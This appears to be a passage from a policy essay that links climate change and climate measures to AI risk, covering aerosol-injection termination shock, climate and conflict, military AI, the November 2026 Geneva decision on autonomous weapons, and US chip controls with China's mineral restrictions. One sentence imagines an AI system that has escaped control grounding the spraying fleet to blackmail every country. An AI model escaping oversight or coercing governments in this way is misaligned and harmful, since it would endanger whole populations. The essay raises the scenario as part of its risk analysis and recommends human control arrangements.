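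### If the spraying stops

If spraying stopped suddenly, the termination shock would unfold over several years, because about a third of the particles would remain after one year and an eighth after two. If the spraying had been masking 1 °C of warming and that warming returned within ten years, the world would warm about five times as fast as it does now. Farmers and wildlife would have far less time to adjust than under the gradual warming that the spraying had prevented.

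Stopping a small solar geoengineering programme would not cause a termination shock. Tang and Kemp cite Parker and Irvine's definition of a shock as warming of at least 0.3 °C per decade, which requires the programme to have been masking about 0.6 °C of warming. Another researcher's stricter definition lowers the masked warming required to 0.4 °C.

Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe" in which a first disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, leaves society unable to continue the spraying. The rapid warming that follows, known as termination shock, then hits the survivors when they are least able to cope. After a nuclear war the temperature swing could be extreme, because soot from burning cities would first make the Earth very cold. Tang and Kemp note that nobody has modelled a nuclear winter and a termination shock together.

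Tang and Kemp generalise this into an argument about latent, or dormant, risk. They also looked for ways aerosol injection could directly cause a catastrophe and found none that seemed likely, though they could not rule out surprises. They worry most that heavy spraying makes the likely outcomes milder but the unlikely ones much worse. It ties the climate to the world economy, so a failure in one spreads to the other.

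Parker and Irvine, among others, think the danger is overstated. They argue that no government would want to stop, and that operators would have several months to resume before much warming occurred. They also calculate that spraying would cost so little that the world's largest economies could afford it even after losing 75% of their output. Tang and Kemp reply that governments in a crisis often neglect cheap and valuable things. An extra three billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have produced $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed low.

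The reply is persuasive about political will, but vaccine production never stopped altogether, and a termination shock requires a stoppage that outlasts the buffer. Much therefore depends on how often disasters large enough to cause such a stoppage happen. Tang and Kemp cite one model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year, or 36% over 50 years of spraying. The estimates they cite for an extreme solar storm, which could disable satellites and power grids for months, range from 0.46% to 20.3% per decade, or from 2% to 68% over 50 years. That range is too wide for anyone to say whether the latent risk is small or large, but the risk certainly increases with the amount of warming the particles hide.

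### Could an AI disaster be the trigger?

Tang and Kemp's reasoning also applies if the first of the two catastrophes is an AI disaster, a case they don't consider. A faulty or hijacked controller would probably not be enough to cause the second, because engineers would have months to disconnect it, return to the simple rule above and resume flights, provided they had kept the skills to do so. An AI-assisted cyberattack would have to do lasting damage to factories, aircraft or power supplies.

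A war that AI helped to start is a more plausible trigger for ending the spraying, because it could destroy both airfields and the cooperation needed to rebuild them. The slow breakdown that Kasirzadeh describes, in which institutions weaken for years until nobody can manage a demanding global project, is also more plausible. Human extinction caused by AI would end the spraying too, but nobody would be left for the warming to harm, so the latent risk matters only for AI disasters that people would otherwise survive.

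Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a severe but survivable AI disaster over 50 years is 5%, that one in five such disasters stops the spraying for good, and that in one in ten of those cases the added warming turns a recoverable disaster into a permanent one. The chance of a permanent disaster arising this way would then be 0.1% over the 50 years.

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

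That figure equals Ord's estimate of the direct existential risk from climate change, so it is far from negligible. It would be close to zero if the particles masked only 0.3 °C of warming.

Aerosol injection could also lower AI risk. If cooling removed a third of the 0.9 points that climate change adds to AI risk on Ord's figures, AI risk would fall by 0.3 points, three times the increase in the example. But this assumes that governments agree about the spraying. If they quarrel over it, geoengineering could add more strain than it removes, and both effects would then raise AI risk.

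Anyone able to keep the fleet grounded, whether a government, a criminal group or an AI system that had escaped control, could also blackmail every country at once. The threat would be credible only if the particles were masking a lot of warming and no one else had aircraft ready.

### Who could do it in 2026

Geoengineering became more respectable during 2026. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of geoengineering research. In September 2026 a leading scientist argued at an event in New York that governments should treat it as a serious option, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). In October more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party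 in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

Private money has filled part of the gap. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, hosted the Reykjavik summit through a programme on climate emergencies. The start-up Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million from investors in 2025. A company that hopes to sell cooling has a reason to keep its particle and software secret, which would make outside checks harder. Some American politicians want to ban the research altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes such state and federal bans and calls for open research that discloses bad results too.

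Deployment would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, according to *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020), which concludes that only large economies could pay. The $18 billion is less than 5% of what five technology companies invested in 2025, so the price alone would not stop the richest firms. They would also need airfields, airspace and a government willing to protect them. The specialised aircraft would take many years to develop, according to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*. Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* reports that deploying in secret would be difficult.

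*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers a programme that would cool the Earth by 1 °C by mid-century. The programme would need at least 100 special aircraft, and the paper finds that ten states have the technical ability to build and run such a fleet. Only the United States and China could go ahead alone against strong opposition. A programme of this size would also exceed both thresholds for a termination shock.

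Some researchers think actors other than states matter too. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, by Reynolds and Wagner, explores how private groups might release large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. This would be difficult because, if each balloon carried 5 kg, lifting a million tonnes a year would take 200 million balloons. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also finds that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the global temperature.

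This is reassuring about eccentric billionaires but much less so about great powers. The two states that could act alone also lead in AI, so a dispute between them over the Earth's temperature would damage the relationship on which an AI treaty depends. Lazard reports that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, while governance lags behind. Two resolutions on solar geoengineering failed to pass at the UN Environment Assembly. The evidence about motives is thin because the articles in Lazard's collection infer them from public information, and governments are still forming their positions.

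SRM360 argues that powerful countries would face significant constraints that make deploying solar geoengineering alone less attractive. Other states might retaliate, or even release substances to warm the planet again. A country that acted alone would also be held responsible for any floods or droughts that followed.

### Better models and human control

Better models could prevent some of these disputes. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold wanted their method to identify disastrous strategies as well as good ones, and to help governments plan a response if another country started spraying. Careless injection could disrupt the monsoon over India, and it is better to discover this in a simulation than by spraying. Fast emulators also let poorer countries run their own studies, and they might help show whether a drought was natural or caused by spraying.

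These benefits come almost entirely from research and planning and don't require AI to control any planes. The steady strategy that performed so well for Dubey and colleagues suggests that little would be lost by leaving out AI control. If people trust the models more than they should, better software could lead to heavier spraying or weaker emission cuts. The safety gain therefore depends on using the models to rule plans out as well as to promote them.

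If governments did go ahead, the slowness of the climate would make human control easier than in most uses of AI. Operators would normally have months to consider a change, so a program could recommend and people could decide. For that to be more than a formality, several arrangements would have to be in place:

- Governments, and not programmers, choose the goal, including how much rainfall counts against temperature and whose losses count most.
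- Independent teams test each major change in physics-based models that played no part in designing it, and compare the results with their own measurements.
- Fixed limits prevent any program from changing the spraying by more than a small amount without approval.
- Staff regularly run the system without AI, so that they can disconnect it at any time.
- Operators can switch off the AI without grounding the planes. An emergency stop that did both would protect people from the software and expose them to a termination shock.

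Human authority would also have to survive a crisis. Tang and Kemp want a plan for resuming spraying flights after a war or a pandemic, which probably means keeping spare aircraft in more than one country. But a government with spare aircraft could also use them to spray on its own terms. Tang and Kemp doubt that any institution could manage all this for decades, and see a small programme as the least bad compromise. It would cool less, but little warming would return if the software, or the governments in charge of it, failed.

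## Climate instability and military AI

Even if no government sprays aerosols into the stratosphere, warming could raise AI risk by making armed conflict more likely. The argument is that insecure governments would then compete harder for weapons, and that this competition would lead them to deploy military AI with too little testing, which could cause an accidental war.

The chain starts with harm from climate change itself, not from any measure against it. Side effects arise only when governments respond to climate instability, for example by using automated towers to watch their borders or sending forces to a thawing Arctic. How much those responses matter depends on how strong the chain is.

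### Does a warmer climate cause conflict?

Researchers can't simply compare hot countries with cold ones, because the two groups differ in wealth, history and much else. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, therefore relied on studies that compare a population with itself at different times. Their basic model was

conflict = β × climate + constant for the place + constant for the period + error

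The constant for the place accounts for whatever makes one country more violent than another on average, and the constant for the period accounts for events that affect every country at once, such as the end of the Cold War. The number β then measures the effect of unusual weather.

Hsiang and colleagues gathered 60 studies of 45 data sets and reanalysed many of them with this model. They expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much the weather in a place normally varies. A shift of one standard deviation towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall raised violence between individuals by 4% and conflict between groups by 14%. The researchers expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. If the effect grew in proportion to the warming, group conflict would rise by 28% to 56%.

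Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all?*, thought this result was far too precise. Nineteen of the 22 studies of modern group conflict included African countries, so the analysis counted many of the same wars several times. It also pooled very different events, from non-violent land grabs to major civil wars. And it left out studies that revisited an earlier finding, so a single result from 2004 represented all the research on national rainfall and civil conflict.

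The critics repeated the analysis for civil conflicts only, including all the main climate variables and comparing each period's conflict with the previous period's weather. The effect fell to 3.5% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison could miss violence that breaks out during a heatwave, but when they used weather from the same period, the effect was only somewhat larger and still indistinguishable from zero.

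Hsiang's team replied by alleging five errors. In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) admitted a minor coding mistake but stood by the main criticism. Hsiang's team had a good answer to the complaint about pooling, since their method allowed the effect to vary between studies. By one of their calculations, the effect could range from a 7.8% fall in conflict to a 40.1% rise.

Since then, the team's estimates have moved closer to the critics' number. In *Climate and Conflict* (2015), Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated that one standard deviation of warming raises group conflict by 11.3%. By 2024 the team had 80 studies, and *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* reports smaller but still highly significant average effects. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, who co-wrote that paper, project a rise of 4.9% to 9.8% in group conflict by 2050 in their summary, *Climate change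 and conflict*.

That is roughly 2.5% for each standard deviation, less than a fifth of the 2013 figure and lower than the critics' estimate. The summary's description of the new effects as "somewhat smaller" understates the drop. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether an average over such different cases is meaningful.

The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, doubts the evidence that climate change causes conflict. Its article *Does climate change cause conflict*, published around the COP30 climate summit in late 2025, points out that a drought may embolden one side in a dispute or leave both too busy surviving to fight. Most studies also use a single hot year as a stand-in for decades of warming, so they cannot show whether people adapt to slow warming or are worn down by repeated shocks.

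*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) is based on the judgments of eleven experts who had often disagreed in print, including Buhaug and Burke. Each expert gave an interview of six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They agreed that other causes mattered much more. Out of 16 possible causes, they ranked climate low and thought low development, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence especially influential.

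The experts expected the effect to grow. On average, they gave a 13% chance that about 2 °C of warming would substantially increase conflict risk, and a 26% chance for about 4 °C. Both figures assume that societies stay at their present level of development, so they are not forecasts. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, objects that the study is ambiguous about whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. The distinction matters here because some of the droughts behind the 3% to 20% would have happened without human greenhouse gas emissions, so cutting emissions could not have prevented them.

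Governments can also weaken the link between weather and violence. Burke and colleagues describe a study of India in which poor monsoons had less effect on rebel violence after the government guaranteed rural jobs. In Indonesia, irrigation weakened the connection between rainfall and violence. Cash payments to poor families in Mexico reduced the effect of heat on murders, but that effect returned to its original level over the next five years.

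### From civil wars to great powers

Nearly all this evidence concerns fighting within countries, but the most dangerous AI arms race is between great powers. Mach and colleagues left out wars between states because their causes are so different from those of smaller-scale violence. Hsiang and colleagues list 30 studies of group conflict but classify only two as dealing with conflict across borders, one covering China from 220 to 1839 and the other Europe from 1500 to 1900. Neither helps much in predicting how states with nuclear weapons will behave.

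A civil war can still affect great powers if they intervene. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone video, and one of its first uses was against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. Some researchers think a severe drought helped cause the Syrian civil war, in which the group expanded, but others dispute this. Even if the drought did contribute, the department would very probably have built something like Maven without it, because American drones had been recording more video than analysts could watch since the earlier wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

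Other programmes have even less to do with climate, and fear of a rival and experience in battle explain them well. When the US Department of Defense announced Replicator in 2023, it wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. In Ukraine, radio jamming has given both armies a strong reason to use drones that can steer themselves over the last part of a flight.

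A classic model of arms races shows where climate damage might enter. Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who also studied war, proposed that

yearly change in own arms = k × rival's arms − a × own arms + g

Here *k* is how strongly a state reacts to its rival, *a* is the restraint that comes from the cost of weapons, and *g* stands for grievances that exist whatever the other side owns. If two rivals are alike and *a* is larger than *k*, both eventually settle at

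arms = g ÷ (a − k)

With invented values of 0.4 for *k*, 0.5 for *a* and 10 for *g*, each side ends up with 100 units of arms. If climate damage raises grievances (*g*) by 2%, each ends up with 102. But if a new technology makes each side slightly more afraid of the other's weapons, raising *k* from 0.4 to 0.41, each ends up with 111. Climate damage could even slow the race. If the cost of floods and storms raises *a* to 0.51, each side ends up with 91.

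The model is crude and ignores strategy, secrecy and alliances, but it gives a reason to expect that an AI arms race depends much more on how rivals react to each other than on outside grievances. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's warning about a perceived AI arms race concerns this kind of reaction and would apply equally in a stable climate.

### How haste leads to accidents

Competition can shorten the time that developers spend on testing. Suppose a system passes a number of independent tests without a single failure. Engineers can then be 95% confident only that

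failure rate < 3 ÷ number of tests

A drone that passes 3,000 tests without an error might still attack the wrong target as often as once in 1,000 missions. If its makers stop at 300 tests to get it into service sooner, the rate could be as high as once in 100. Both figures assume that the tests resemble the battlefield, where an enemy will deliberately create conditions that nobody tested.

Such mistakes have already happened with older automated weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. These errors did not widen the war because the aircraft were friendly, but a similar error against a rival's aircraft during a crisis could start a war.

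Faster weapons also leave people less time to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to think. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much those minutes are worth. Suppose officers need ten minutes on average to recognise a false alarm, with some alarms taking much longer than others. If the time follows the usual model for random waiting times, the share of false alarms still unresolved after *t* minutes is

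e^(−t/10)

Officers would fail to resolve 22% of false alarms in time if they had 15 minutes to decide, and 61% if they had five. AI could also help them by speeding up checks. If it cut the average checking time to three minutes, only 19% of false alarms would remain unresolved after five minutes. The danger is greatest if competition produces fast weapons before anyone builds fast, reliable ways to check warnings.

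A conflict can escalate without any malfunction. One side's drones might move closer to get a better view, the other side's software might classify the approach as an attack and open fire, and the first side's drones might fire back before either commander understood what was happening.

This part of the chain is plausible, but the only evidence for it is a few accidents and near misses with older systems, because no war is known to have begun because of AI. Armed forces also have their own strong reason to test weapons, since unreliable ones can kill the soldiers who use them.

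### Multiplying the links

The effect shrinks quickly when each step passes on only part of it. In the example below, the 10% is close to the top of Burke and colleagues' range for 2050, and all the other figures are invented.

| Link | Part passed on | Increase that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Warming raises group conflict | – | 10% |
| Conflict strengthens arms competition between great powers | One fifth | 2% |
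| Competition leads to hasty use of military AI | Half | 1% |
| Haste raises the chance of accidental war | Half | 0.5% |

If the chance of an accidental war involving AI is otherwise 2% over 50 years, the chain adds 0.5% of that, or 0.01 percentage points. A climate policy that prevented a tenth of the extra conflict would lower AI risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is tiny compared with the policy's benefit to the climate.

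Even if every later link passed on the full 10%, the chain would add only 0.2 percentage points. Ord suggests that climate change raises AI risk by about a tenth, which implies 0.9 points. Most of that increase would therefore have to come from something else, such as the strain on attention and cooperation that Ord mainly had in mind.

The figure in the example could still be too low, because a link can amplify an effect as well as weaken it, and averages hide rare cases that matter a great deal. For example, a dispute between India and Pakistan over shared rivers would involve two nuclear powers from the start. Mach and colleagues also warn that severe warming could affect conflict in unprecedented ways, so studies of past weather may be of little use for predicting conflict in a world 4 °C warmer.

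### Measures that enter the chain

Most military planning for climate threats is ordinary adaptation. In 2018 Hurricane Michael wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, and it makes sense for armed forces to build stronger hangars and prepare for disaster relief. These measures don't increase AI risk. Military planning might increase it if planners came to see warming mainly as a source of enemies and spent money meant for climate resilience on drones and surveillance.

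Automated border surveillance is closely related to weapons development. Anduril, an American defence company, began with towers that use AI to detect people crossing the US-Mexico border. It now also makes autonomous aircraft and weapons, and the same software platform connects its towers and drones. Border contracts therefore helped build a supplier of military AI.

But the US government bought the towers to control migration in general, and most people who flee storms and droughts stay in their own country. The towers are a side effect of a climate measure only when a government buys them because it expects climate migrants. A government that wants to respond to such migration without supporting weapons makers can instead fund job guarantees or irrigation where the migrants come from, which may also reduce violence.

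Arctic deployments are more worrying because they bring new machines close to nuclear forces. As the sea ice shrinks, ships can reach more of the region, and governments send patrols to watch them. Russia keeps many of its nuclear-armed submarines there, and the shortest path for missiles between Russia and the United States crosses the Arctic. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that they thought might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was harmless.

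Poor communications make drone patrols in the Arctic more dangerous. Satellites above the equator are very low in the sky or out of sight near the pole, so drones there may have to do more without a human operator. Russia and its rivals would compete in the Arctic even if the ice stayed, so only the patrols added because of melting ice count as a response to warming. Governments could make these patrols safer by keeping autonomous weapons away from submarine bases and early-warning radars, and by telling one another about exercises in advance.

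Disputes over climate interventions could affect AI risk more directly than any of these measures. If one great power sprayed aerosols into the stratosphere against another's wishes, both might use automated systems, one to guard the aircraft and the other to threaten them. Such a dispute would involve great powers from the outset, so it could contribute to an arms race without first having to spread from a local conflict.

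### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first called on states to ban them by 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). In August 2026 they repeated the appeal and warned that technology had moved further ahead of regulation.

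On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

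JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most participating governments wanted a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russian opposition. The conference's Swiss president defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately.

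According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. The final decision keeps the later date but drops the commitment to a treaty. This is a delay of at least a year compared with the seven countries' plan, and the loss will be much greater if the text turns out to be voluntary.

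Climate change played no visible part in this delay. The parties disagreed about whether existing law was adequate, and their military interests differed. But the effect of the delay can be compared with that of climate damage. The invented 2% chance of accidental war, spread evenly over 50 years, is 0.04 percentage points a year. If binding rules removed a fifth of that risk, each year without them would add 0.008 points. A 15-month delay would then add 0.01 points, as much AI risk as climate damage adds over 50 years by making accidental war more likely.

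The rules would probably remove less than a fifth of the danger. They would bind only the states that accept them, and the United States and Russia are among the most reluctant. The convention also covers conventional weapons, so an agreement under it would not regulate the software in nuclear warning systems. If the rules removed a fiftieth of the danger, the delay would have to last more than 12 years to have as large an effect as the chain.

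The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A climate measure that turned great powers against each other could therefore delay the rules even after the United States and Russia had dropped their present objections. If a dispute over solar geoengineering delayed effective rules by five years, it would add 0.04 points to AI risk, four times as much as the chain adds. To limit AI risk, a government considering such a measure should first try to keep the dispute out of the weapons talks, for example by agreeing with its rivals to negotiate the two issues separately.

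## Chip controls, critical minerals and climate diplomacy

The United States limits China's access to the chips used to train frontier AI. China refines most of the minerals used in electric motors and batteries, and can limit their export in return. A measure against AI risk could therefore slow the spread of clean energy, and a dispute over clean energy could make the two governments less willing to work together on AI.

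### What the chip controls restrict, and why

Since 7 October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or the machines that make advanced chips. Americans also need a licence to help certain Chinese factories produce such chips. The US government has revised these controls many times, and its stated reasons for them have changed.

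| Rule | What it does | Reasons related to AI risk | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making machines | Weapons of mass destruction; autonomous military systems | China's military modernisation; human rights abuses |
| January 2025, since withdrawn | Extends chip licences to many more countries and restricts the export of the most advanced closed models | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | American leadership in AI; mass surveillance |
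| January 2026 | Loosens the rules for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Screening of military users | Technological superiority; enough chips for American customers |
| November 2026 | Stops Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries' data centres | Training of advanced models in "countries of concern" | Keeping the American lead |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives mostly military reasons for the original rule. Misuse by criminals or terrorists became prominent only in the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), which also promised to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". Neither announcement mentions loss of control over AI.

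Commercial motives are clearest in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials used to refuse licences to export H200 chips to China by default. They now consider each application separately, but the seller must show that American customers won't have to wait, and may ship China at most half as many chips as it ships to US customers. These conditions protect American buyers but do little to make AI safer.

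An analyst should therefore attribute only part of the controls' side effects to AI safety. The controls might lower AI risk by leaving fewer developers able to build frontier AI or, if the argument for staying ahead is right, by giving the United States a longer lead. Both benefits shrink when Chinese companies get around the controls. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and that the November 2026 rule is meant to prevent this by making data centres identify their users. The rule also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

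### China's answer in minerals

China began to restrict mineral exports less than a year after the first chip controls. It usually says these restrictions are meant to protect national security, so the third column of the table shows what happened shortly before each restriction and does not prove a motive.

| Date | China's step | What came before | Main use in clean energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | US chip controls; Dutch limits on chip-making machines | Small amounts in some solar cells |
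| December 2023 | Licences for more kinds of graphite | Tighter US chip controls, three days before the announcement in October | Batteries |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | No single event | Glass for solar panels |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | New US chip controls, one day earlier | Batteries, through graphite |
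| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, indium and two other metals | A new US tariff of 10% on Chinese goods | Some thin-film solar panels |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, and magnets containing them | Much larger US tariffs, two days earlier | Electric cars and wind turbines |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, battery materials and equipment, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | US restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, ten days earlier | Batteries, electric cars and wind turbines |

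China's clearest responses to chip controls did little harm to clean energy, because the gallium and germanium it restricted matter much more to chipmakers and armies than to solar companies. Graphite, which is in nearly every lithium-ion battery, is the important exception. China imposed the most damaging restriction, on rare earths in April 2025, in response to tariffs that had nothing to do with AI safety. The October 2025 package is harder to classify, because the US rule that preceded it applied to blacklisted companies of all kinds, including many chip companies.

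Small quantities of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep their strength in a hot motor. China makes 94% of the strongest permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some carmakers outside China cut production or briefly closed factories. Trade later recovered, but prices did not return to normal. In 2026 the IEA found that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China.

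Even these prices have little effect on what drivers pay. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would make a car cost 0.1% more. If battery materials tripled in price, electric cars and storage systems would cost about 5% more. A complete halt in supply is far more dangerous than high prices, because a factory can't finish a car without its motor. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October 2025 rare earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, although most of that is ordinary manufacturing.

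Suppose that retaliation for chip controls tripled the price of battery materials for two years, and that buyers outside China responded to the 5% price rise by buying 10% fewer electric cars. If they would otherwise have bought 8 million a year, and each car would have avoided 30 tonnes of CO2 over its life, the extra emissions would be

2 × 0.10 × 8 million × 30 tonnes = 48 million tonnes

All these figures except the 5% are invented. The result is about 0.00002 °C of warming, less than the low case for staying ahead in AI.

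China's most damaging export control is still in force in December 2026. Exporters need a licence for each sale of the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. China has suspended the controls it announced in October 2025 until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers is also suspended until 27 January, except for sales to the US military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

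Stockpiles give importers fairly cheap protection, but only for a while. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the main supplier. Building a separate supply chain for magnets would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Planned mines are well ahead of planned magnet factories, so for years some of the new ore may still have to go to China.

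### More electricity for the same work

Chip controls might also raise emissions inside China by leaving its companies with less efficient chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same amount of text. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that spring that Huawei's largest AI system used more than twice as much power per calculation as Nvidia's best. This second gap is larger partly because the H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Neither figure comes from measurements at a working data centre, and both are old for a fast-moving industry, but both indicate that Chinese chips were less efficient.

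The Financial Times also reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres with domestic chips. At half price, a data centre that uses 40% more electricity than an unsubsidised one with Nvidia chips still has a 30% lower power bill, so its owner has little reason to worry about the waste.

If data centres use an amount of electricity *E* on domestic chips, and those chips need *r* times as much electricity as the alternative, then

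extra electricity = E × (1 − 1/r)

Suppose *E* is 50 TWh a year, more than a quarter of what the world's AI data centres used in 2025. With *r* at 1.4, the extra electricity is 14.3 TWh. China's environment ministry calculated that the country's electricity caused an average of 531 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour in 2023. At that rate, the extra emissions would be about 7.6 million tonnes a year, or about 15.5 million tonnes with *r* at 2.4. Ten years of emissions at the higher figure would warm the planet by about 0.00007 °C.

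The calculation assumes that Chinese companies do the same amount of AI work with or without the controls. If chip scarcity makes them do less, emissions rise less or fall. With *r* at 1.4, emissions fall if the controls reduce the work by more than 29%. The controls could therefore raise or lower emissions, but the effect is small either way.

China's own policy also explains some of the inefficiency. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market when the first H200s arrived in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally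 reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The controls gave Beijing a strong reason to want this independence, but American officials could no longer remove the inefficiency just by issuing licences.

### Quarrels over clean energy

Disputes over clean-energy trade also make cooperation on AI harder. In 2024 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100% and on Chinese solar cells to 50%, and the European Union added duties of up to 35.3% on Chinese electric cars. Since June 2022, American customs officers have also stopped solar panels that may contain material made with forced labour in Xinjiang.

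Most of these measures are meant to protect domestic industries or punish abuses, not to reduce climate risk, and they make clean products more expensive. A defender could answer that voters support climate policy for longer if it creates jobs at home. The EU's carbon border charge, by contrast, is meant to cut emissions. From 2026, importers of goods such as steel and cement must pay for the CO2 released in making them, which stops foreign producers from gaining an advantage by polluting more. China has objected to the charge as a trade barrier.

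Clean-energy policy can also affect AI by making a country more reliant on Chinese batteries and magnets, which gives it more to lose from a dispute over chips. Tang reports that in November 2026 President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump did not say that minerals were the reason, and carmakers and arms manufacturers would depend on Chinese magnets even without climate policy.

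### The suspension of August 2022

The clearest case of one dispute closing several channels between the United States and China was over Taiwan, not chips or clean energy. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, which China claims as its territory, on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States. Three were military, including talks between commanders and meetings on safety at sea. The others were climate talks and cooperation on drug control, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

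Climate talks had no connection with Taiwan, but Beijing could show displeasure by suspending them because Washington wanted them. Talks on AI safety would be vulnerable in the same way. Losing military contacts is a more direct danger, because officers may need them to stop an accident from becoming a war.

President Biden and President Xi agreed to resume climate talks on 14 November 2022, just over three months after the suspension. They did not agree to restore high-level military talks until a year later.

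The chip controls of October 2022, the largest restrictions yet, came while the climate talks were suspended. The leaders resumed the talks five weeks later, which they would have been unlikely to do if chip controls seriously damaged climate diplomacy. Later cases are similar.

| Measure | What followed in the other field |
|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Agreement to resume climate talks, five weeks later |
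| Tighter US chip controls, October 2023 | US-China climate statement, four weeks later |
| US tariffs on electric cars and solar cells, announced 14 May 2024 | First official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva the same day |
| EU duties on electric cars, October 2024 | EU-China climate statement, July 2025 |

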